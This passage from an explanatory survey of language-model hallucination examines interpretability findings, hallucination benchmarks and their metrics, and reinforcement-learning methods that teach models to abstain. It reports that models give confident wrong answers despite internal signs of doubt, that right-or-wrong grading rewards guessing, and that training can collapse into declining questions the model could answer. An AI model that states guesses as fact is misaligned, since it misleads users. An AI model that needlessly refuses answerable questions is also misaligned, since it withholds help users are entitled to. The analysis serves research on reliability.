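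This experiment shows that open rubrics would make a developer more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, but not that models trained under such rubrics would hallucinate less. That depends on how well training can teach abstention. Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well only when given explicit rules would still mislead most of them.

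### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Incentives explain why training might favour guessing, and in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced part of what happens inside Claude when it answers one question and declines another. According to Better Than Good's *Why AI models hallucinate*, a pathway that leads to "I don't know" is active by default for every question. When Claude recognises a person or thing it has information about, a "known entity" feature suppresses this pathway, which lets Claude answer. Claude can hallucinate when a person's name is familiar enough to trigger the feature but it has little information about them. The researchers could reliably cause hallucinations by manipulating these features.

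*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar mechanism. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

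The features were found using a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model made from it. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing sign of unfamiliarity to abstention. The features also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the point in the text where the model generates its answer.

Recognising a name is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact. Kalai's name appears on many research papers, so DeepSeek-V3 may well recognise it even if the training text never gave his birthday. This could explain why it gave three dates instead of abstaining, although nobody has traced how the model produced them. It would also fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors that look like knowledge are most common on popular subjects, where recognition is strongest. If so, suppressing "I don't know" leaves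 some doubt unreported, but the model would still have made some errors if it had acted on a familiarity signal.

### The commit–abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that control whether a model answers or abstains, in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several steps and lacked a document needed for one of them.

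Before generating its first token, a model gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score of any token that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention. A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

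The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91. Yet the models leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

A language model's main components, its attention heads and MLP sublayers, each add their output to a running total, so the researchers could split the margin into separate contributions. They attached an adjustable gate to each one and set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to close every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting". In a separate run, they added pressure to open every gate and labelled components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The two groups together made up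 2% to 12% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The components that promote answering tended to come earlier. Support for answering grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, that support dropped sharply in the remaining layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model contains signs that a question is unanswerable, but that these often come too late and are too weak to overturn the earlier support for answering.

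They tested this by strengthening each kind of component by up to three times. Strengthening the components that promote abstention cut the share of unanswerable questions that were answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the components that promote commitment did the opposite, raising the first share to 42% and lowering the second to 21%. Both interventions work like moving a threshold, reducing one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

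Removing components gave less tidy results. Without the abstention-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering on 17% of questions and the other way on 8%, as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, with switches to answering on 32% of questions and to abstaining on only 3%. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components outside the circuit. The "commitment-promoting" components therefore seem important for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the label doesn't describe them well. The circuit clearly affects whether models answer, but the account of early commitment and late correction is probably too simple.

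Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to abstain. It decided correctly on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.78. It also beat the margin on two datasets it had not been trained on. The contributions therefore contain information about answerability that the model loses when it adds them together.

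Most of this improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The overall accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions the models answered anyway fell only from about 30% to 25%. This complicates the incentive explanation, because models whose only fault was a habit of guessing would rarely decline a question they could answer. Before the improvement, these models did so about as often as they answered a question they should have declined.

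The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Marta Oldrey's birthday is. A model may detect that a passage lacks an answer more easily than it detects an error in a date it has stored. The relevant signals also seem to differ, since semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on factual errors in Farquhar and colleagues' tests but only about 0.53 on questions that the passage doesn't answer. The circuit is good evidence that models can answer despite internal signs of doubt, but weaker evidence about how strong those signs are when they get a fact wrong.

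### Reasoning models and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention. Some questions had unknown answers, false premises or missing details, while others depended on opinion or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, although reasoning before answering gives them more opportunity to notice a problem with a question. Reasoning training made them worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning models get the most training.

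The dominance argument offers a likely reason. If training rewards only a correct final answer, an abstention earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns a reward, as on a test marked only right or wrong. *AbstentionBench* doesn't establish that this caused the decline. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem has a solution, even though the models fail to abstain when it has none. This gives some reason to think that the models in the decline hadn't simply lost the ability to detect bad questions.

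More recent results suggest that reasoning doesn't inevitably cause poor abstention. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment all reason before answering. With no scoring rules stated, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%, judging by their scores. These questions all have answers, unlike many in *AbstentionBench*, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, such a wide range among reasoning models suggests that other training choices matter a great deal.

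### Does a transformer have any internal state of ignorance?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, so they say it has no way to withhold an answer. Its probabilities measure how well a continuation fits patterns in text, not whether it is true. When the training text has little on a subject, the model finds only a weak pattern and fills the gap with something plausible. On their account, a model produces "I do not know" when the context resembles places where it has seen that phrase, and the phrase has no internal counterpart. They conclude that better incentives can't change this.

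The first step proves little, because a model can also generate the tokens "I don't know." Without any instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. This is a learned pattern, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would say, but it matters to users whether the model abstains on the right questions.

The circuit evidence counts against their stronger claim that a transformer has nothing inside it to guide abstention. Ferrando and colleagues found features that mark an entity as unfamiliar, and changing those features changed whether the model refused. Nguyen and colleagues found information about unanswerable questions in all ten models they tested. A signal that is usually stronger when an answer would be wrong is useful for abstention, even if the signal is only statistical and real ignorance requires some awareness of the world.

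The open-rubric scores provide a further test on frontier models. If GPT-5 had no information about which of its answers were doubtful, stating a penalty could only make it abstain at random, which would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion and bring its score of 0.05 closer to zero. Instead, its score rose to 0.18. Its accuracy when told to guess barely changed (0.50 compared with 0.49), so the added instructions don't seem to have made it much better at answering the questions, and it must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

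Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a program outside the model that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. They say the model kept giving false answers without it, even after prompting or fine-tuning had made abstention available. But a check against a reliable database would block false answers whether or not the model had any internal sign of doubt, so its success can't show that such signs are absent. The failures of prompting and fine-tuning show only that those attempts were incomplete.

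Their argument is stronger for errors that no internal signal marks, which may include a model's claim that Obama was born in Chicago. If no signal marks this error, rewarding abstention would give the model no basis for declining that question in particular, but checking the answer against a database that lists his birthplace as Honolulu would catch it.

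## Do models that know more also abstain better?

Comparisons across models show no simple link between knowing more and abstaining better, because how often a model abstains depends little on how much it knows. If there were such a link, hallucination would fade as developers built larger models. It is harder to tell whether models that know more are better at choosing which questions to decline, because published scores don't show how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly.

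### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, launched a benchmark of knowledge and abstention in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept a set that was hard for models from many companies. Models answer without a search engine and are instructed to give only the answer. The instructions also say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state a penalty.

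Another model then grades the responses. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the benchmark's measures are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

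net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score subtracts a point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

The hallucination rate counts every wrong answer, including hedged ones. The instructions leave little room for hedging, though, and the grader counts a response that admits ignorance and then guesses as an abstention. More importantly, the rate is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions or of all the answers it gave.

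In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

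In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the original test, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrong. This matches its net score of 20 (57 − 37) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from that time. The remaining 6% were abstentions and partially correct answers. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 39% were wrong.

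The same arithmetic gives more detail about other models' results on the original test. All figures are percentages except the net score, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 | 26 |

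GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 gave about two-thirds more wrong answers. The hallucination rate can mislead. Claude's rate was much lower than Gemini's, yet the two models were wrong on nearly the same share of all questions, and on nearly the same share (about 30%) of the questions they answered. Claude's rate was lower mainly because it had fewer right answers and more abstentions, which made the rate's denominator larger.

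The ranking by net score depends on the penalty for errors. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point per error. GPT-5.5 would then score about 38 and Claude about 36, reversing their order. A company that uses a model for medical questions would want a heavier penalty than one that uses it to suggest search terms, so no single net score can rank models for every purpose.

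### Similar knowledge, different abstention

Models with the same accuracy can abstain at quite different rates. In the original study, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both right on 39% of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues report hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. The two models were therefore wrong on about 39% and 49% of all questions, respectively.

This difference may not be a stable trait of the models. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, the same two models again had equal accuracy, but when the researchers stated no scoring rules, GPT-5 abstained slightly more often than Grok 4. The two tests used different questions, and only the AA-Omniscience prompt included the instruction that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. Grok 4 may respond to that instruction more than GPT-5 does.

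Comparing models within one family is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate of 50%. Their accuracy was about the same, at 56% and 55%, but wrong answers fell from roughly 39% to 22% of all questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro probably achieved this by declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong. It can't have declined questions at random. It was right on about 71% of the questions that it clearly answered, so if its abstentions had been random, it would have been right on about 71% of the declined questions too. It would then have known far more than any other model at the time. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, would have reached only about 63% even if it had been right on everything it declined. We can't tell from this comparison how well Gemini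 3.1 Pro chose what to decline, because it may also have learned new facts and then withheld some of them.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of models that looks even closer. The benchmark picks random entries from Wikidata, a public database of people, places, works and organisations. For each entry, a model must write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. Software first detects abstentions, then compares each overview with the Wikipedia description to check that the model wrote about the right entry. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both passed this check on 38.80% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and abstained on 31.20%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and abstained on 2.53%.

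Robertson and colleagues take the equal 38.80% as a sign that the models have equally broad knowledge, but Llama declined many more questions and might have answered some of them correctly. If Llama had declined at random, its 56% success rate on the questions it answered would apply to all the questions, and it would know much more than Gemma. Their knowledge is nearly equal only if Llama would have got almost every declined question wrong. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Either way, Llama gave about half as many false overviews as Gemma for the same number of acceptable ones.

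The check is fairly rough, matching human judgement 79% of the time. It also tests only whether a model has the right subject. Even in the overviews that passed, both models got about half of the requested facts wrong or left them out.

### Low rates from models that know very little

Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, declined the vast majority of AA-Omniscience questions and had a net score of −1, as Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Other models of similar size scored between −70 and −89 because they tried to answer most questions. In a later version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, from about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. Its net score and hallucination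 rate together imply that it was wrong on about 1% of the questions and right on at most about 1%.

MiniCPM5-1B is good evidence that a model needs hardly any knowledge to abstain often. But a model that would get almost everything wrong can do nearly as well as possible by declining every question, without judging any of them individually, so its frequent abstention is poor evidence that it can recognise its own errors. If GPT-5.5 declined every question, it would lose the 57% that it would have answered correctly. OpenAI's Māori example is similar, in that ignorance is easiest to recognise when it is almost total.

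Abstaining well is harder for its larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, because that model can answer slightly more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, for a net score of −12. About 28% of its attempts were therefore correct. Qwen3.5 9B, which has more than three times as many parameters, got only 16% of all questions right, so MiniCPM5-2B would be unlikely to reach 28% if it answered everything. It was probably selecting questions on which it had a better chance. But it selected poorly, since about seven in ten of its attempts failed and it would have scored higher by never answering.

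How often a model abstains also doesn't show how reliable its answers are. In KGHaluBench, GPT-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 50%. When they answered, GPT-oss-20b wrote about the wrong thing 50% of the time and GPT-5-mini 8%.

Jackson and colleagues found that the larger open models in their study were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The latest results, from the Artificial Analysis *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard current in December 2026, fit this finding. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by the small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which means it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore about 57%.

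The Gemini 4 models show that a frontier model can have a low rate, as a tiny one can. A 4% rate means they are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's figure. But neither is in the top three for net score, where third place is 64, so their accuracy is at most about 66%, at least 13 points below the leader's. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of this gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from withholding right answers.

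### Why a hallucination rate can't settle the question

Artificial Analysis interprets the hallucination rate as a measure of how often a model answers when it doesn't know the answer. That would be accurate if models declined only questions they would have got wrong. But when a model declines a question it would have got right, that question is added to the denominator, which lowers the rate.

Suppose GPT-5.5 had declined to answer 30 of every 57 questions it got right and changed nothing else. It would have given about half as many right answers and still been wrong on 37% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would have dropped from 86% to 51%.

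The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.1 was right on 36% of the questions and wrong on about 31%, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gave its hallucination rate as 48%. By about September 2026, on the same version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67% and wrong on about 24%, but its hallucination rate was about 73%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Those questions fell from 64% of the test to 33%, a proportionally larger drop than the drop in wrong answers.

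This affects how Artificial Analysis ranks models overall. Its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly instead of abstaining on one question in every hundred, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This would slightly lower its Index score, even though the model answered more questions correctly and made no new errors.

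The net score avoids this fault, since a right answer always raises it. But it can't reveal why a right answer is missing. Consider two invented models that each face 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Declined questions it would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| B | 36 | 24 | 40 | 0 |

Both models have an accuracy of 36%, a hallucination rate of 37.5% and a net score of 12. Model A would have been right on 60% of the questions it declined, the same rate as on those it answered, so its choice of which to decline was no better than random. Model B knows much less, but it would have been wrong on every question it declined. Model A needs a better way to choose which questions to decline, while more knowledge would help Model B. Only the last column distinguishes them, and neither AA-Omniscience nor KGHaluBench reports it.

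### A measure that could

Researchers can estimate how a model would have done on the questions it declined by asking them again and telling it to guess. Kalai and colleagues did nearly this when they told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA. Their figures imply that, by abstaining, the model had avoided about 73% of the errors it would have made by guessing and lost about 27% of the right answers. Random abstention would have removed the same share of both.

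Those two shares are a fairer basis for comparing models than any hallucination rate, because each has its own denominator. A model doesn't score worse for having few errors to avoid, and it can't improve its figures by withholding right answers. A single pair of shares still doesn't separate a model's judgement from its caution, since a more cautious model avoids more errors but also loses more right answers. Researchers should vary the stated penalty for errors and compare models at the point where each avoids, say, half of its potential errors. If knowledge improves abstention, models that know more should lose a smaller share of their right answers at that point.

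Models that know more may not abstain better, because the questions they learn to answer may include many of those that were easiest to recognise as unfamiliar. The errors that remain may more often be of the kind that Cheang and colleagues found on popular subjects, where a false association resembles knowledge inside the model. A model that knows more could then give fewer wrong answers, yet have a larger discrimination gap on the questions it still gets wrong. To check for this, researchers would need to compare models on familiar and obscure subjects separately.

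Artificial Analysis could run most of this test with its existing questions by adding a second pass in which models must guess. The results would show whether the Gemini 4 models have 4% hallucination rates because they withhold mainly answers that would be wrong, or because they withhold a great many answers.

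## Can training teach a model when to abstain?

If hallucination were only unreported uncertainty, training should remove most of it while losing few correct answers, because it would only have to connect the model's existing uncertainty signal to the words "I don't know". If models also have a discrimination gap, training will eventually remove right answers along with wrong ones.

A lower hallucination rate doesn't show that training has taught a model when to abstain, because declining more questions also lowers the rate. Suppose a calibrated model has 80% confidence in half of its 100 answers and 40% in the rest. Without any training, a filter could withhold the less confident half, leaving 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the model after training also answers 50 questions and gets 40 right, training has only moved it along an existing trade-off between error and coverage, the share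 of questions answered. If it gets 45 of the 50 right, training has improved the trade-off. A fair comparison therefore requires both methods to answer the same share of questions.

### Why a fixed "I don't know" label goes wrong

The simplest way to teach abstention is to train a model on questions with "I don't know" as the correct response. But whether that response is correct depends on what the model has learned. If a model has learned Marta Oldrey's birthday, this training teaches it to withhold the date.

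Researchers test the model first and write the training labels to fit what it knows. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. This test is crude, since a model that is right once in 256 attempts counts as knowing the answer. The labels also go out of date as training changes which facts the model can recall.

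Fine-tuning on labels of this kind for factual questions can make a model abstain on problems it previously solved. Before this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 83% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Afterwards, it abstained on 91% of them and solved 2%.

### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by grading whatever the model currently produces. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one a reward. It then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

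TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule, this favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a group of responses to a question contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score above the average and become more likely. Once the model starts to produce right answers to that question, those score higher than the abstentions, so what training favours changes with the model's knowledge. When Wei and colleagues added their fixed labels to this reward, the model's net score fell from 37.2 to 32.7 on their main test. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model changed.

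They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives the closed-book results on CRAG as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama | reward for accuracy only | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama | TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen | none | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
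| Qwen | reward for accuracy only | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | TruthRL | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

Compared with the untrained model, Llama's wrong answers fell by 28 points and its right answers by only 1.4. This looks much like what we would expect if the model already had doubts that it wasn't reporting. But this comparison understates the loss of right answers, because reinforcement learning also makes models better at answering. Compared with the same model trained for accuracy alone, TruthRL reduced right answers by about 4 points for Llama and about 10 for Qwen. About 30% of the answers that Llama still gave were wrong.

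### How training collapses into silence

Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are common. Each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the result the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama with TruthRL's rewards in small batches of 64, it soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

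Raising the penalty for errors can abruptly change how often a model abstains. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, where about 70% of its answers were right at the start. With an error penalty of about 0.6 or 1.9, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 90% confident, and this one should have been that confident on many of those problems.

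*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Let σ(*v*) be the probability that the model answers, where σ is an S-shaped function and training adjusts *v*. The effect of a reward on *v* is proportional to the slope σ′(*v*), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect is proportional to the same slope, so it fades just when it is needed. The proof covers a simplified model in which questions share a limited confidence signal, not an ordinary transformer. In experiments on two real models, though, the smaller one stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it could still solve.

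GRPO can also erase the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong. The wrong answer gets a value of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A lone right answer gets +2.65, so when answers are this rare, the model learns a 50% confidence threshold for answering, whatever penalty the developer chose.

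### Estimating knowledge during training

KARL tries to avoid the trap by using each new group of responses to test whether the question is within the model's knowledge. If at least one response is right, the question counts as within it, and right answers earn +1 while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no response is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use these rewards and the other half give +1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the second half, errors and abstentions score the same, so a group containing only those has no effect and can't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's rewards, which turn many of the remaining errors into abstentions. Without the accuracy-only half of the first stage, Llama's share of right answers on Natural Questions (a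 set of real search queries) fell from 42.7% to 36.0%. When the first stage used only accuracy rewards, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reward.

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 of these questions. The table shows their closed-book results in percentages.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
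| Llama | none | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama | reward for accuracy only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama | TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen | none | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen | reward for accuracy only | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | TruthRL | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| Qwen | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL clearly improves both models, which give more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than before training. Its advantage over TruthRL is less clear. KARL has the higher reliability score with both models, but on the paper's scoring a model that always abstains gets zero, the same as one that is always wrong. If each error instead subtracts one point, KARL scores higher than TruthRL with Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

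Part of the difference is probably that KARL's rewards make riskier answers worthwhile. Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven of them are attempts with a 20% chance of being right. If the eighth is an abstention, it earns +1 if all seven attempts fail, which happens 21% of the time (0.8⁷), and −1 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.58, almost the same as the 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60 that another attempt would average. The break-even chance of being right in such a group is therefore about 20% before GRPO rescales the rewards, compared with 50% for TruthRL, and it rises as more of the group abstains. KARL has solved a problem with collapse, but these results don't show that its models are better at identifying their errors.

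*CalibraRL* uses finer rewards, in a setting where the model also receives retrieved documents. It penalizes a wrong answer more if the model gave it high probability, and its reward for abstaining depends on how often the other responses in the group were right. It reports higher precision (the share of answers that are right) than TruthRL in all six combinations of two models and three datasets, but higher precision doesn't always mean a better net score. With Llama on Natural Questions, the published scores imply that right answers fell from about 34% to 27% of all questions and wrong ones from 19% to 12%, so the net score didn't change. With Qwen on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, right answers rose from about 24% to 26% and wrong ones fell from 23% to 19%, which is an improvement whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

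### Comparing training with a filter

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after abstention training at matched coverage. They withheld the least confident answers of each model's earlier version until it answered the same share of questions as the trained one. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three closed-book datasets.

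The older fixed-label method did worse than a filter based on semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and dataset. TruthRL did better than the filter in eight. On average, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the filter.

However, TruthRL did better because its training also corrected some of the model's answers, not because it chose better questions to decline. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for the semantic entropy filter and 59.5% for a cruder filter based on token probabilities.

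Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a filter. With a probe as the filter, this combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The margin is small, but a developer can change the filter's threshold at any time. TruthRL's coverage is hard to adjust even by retraining. When the researchers varied its reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

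Others have reached similar conclusions about how to control when a model abstains. Che and colleagues propose training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold to decide which answers to withhold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) still has the model decide when to abstain, but trains it on a range of stated confidence targets because a fixed penalty gives each trained model only one balance between accuracy and coverage.

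In the other comparison from October 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-14B. They compared scores at two required levels of confidence, 65% and 85%, rather than at matched coverage. Their baseline filter used the model's own P(True), rescaled to match its actual accuracy. They tested four versions of reinforcement learning against this baseline, as well as a "selector", a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer is right.

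On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% level, where the baseline filter let through only 2 of 2,000 answers. The result at the 65% level is more informative because the two methods happened to have nearly equal coverage, about 40%. The selector cut the error rate there from 23.0% to 16.2%. Both methods screened the same answers, so the whole gain came from separating right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

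In tests by Terven and colleagues, none of the four versions of reinforcement learning beat the baseline filter on average, and the differences between them were inconclusive. This is weak evidence against the approach, since each run used only 504 questions and none tested TruthRL's own recipe.

In both papers, a separate component chose what to withhold at least as well as a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues provide the better evidence because they matched both coverage and training data. In their comparison, a filter on the untrained model identified errors as well as TruthRL did, so much of the doubt TruthRL learned to express was there before training. But the original model would have correctly answered one in six of the questions that either method declined, and more than a quarter of the answers TruthRL gave were still wrong. Unreported doubt explains a large share of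 these models' errors, but a discrimination gap remains after training them to express that doubt.

Prompting alone can bring out some of this doubt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs for right answers, errors and abstentions, asked for a confidence score, and added principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". To score the abstentions, they made the models guess on the questions they had declined, then subtracted the share of right answers lost from the share of potential errors avoided. Averaged over three models, the score was 28.7% higher than for the best confidence filter at the same coverage, although GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower than it did with the filter.

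### Does the skill carry over to new questions?

Some of the abstention learned in training transfers to other datasets. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but their Llama model's closed-book errors on Natural Questions fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, with almost no loss of right answers. On GSM8K, its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and it solved slightly more problems. After KARL's training on Natural Questions, Llama's errors on the biomedical questions of BioASQ fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also interprets its results as a sign that abstention transfers beyond the subjects used in training.

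Other results are worse. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about when things happened. Supervised training helped somewhat on other kinds of question, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident, and the paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalise. A version of *CalibraRL* trained on TriviaQA had a net score of 9.7 on Natural Questions but −1.4 on HotpotQA, where never answering would have scored higher. TruthRL's Llama model also scored below zero on MuSiQue, the hardest of its four datasets, even though training cut its error rate there from 64.7% to 16.0%.

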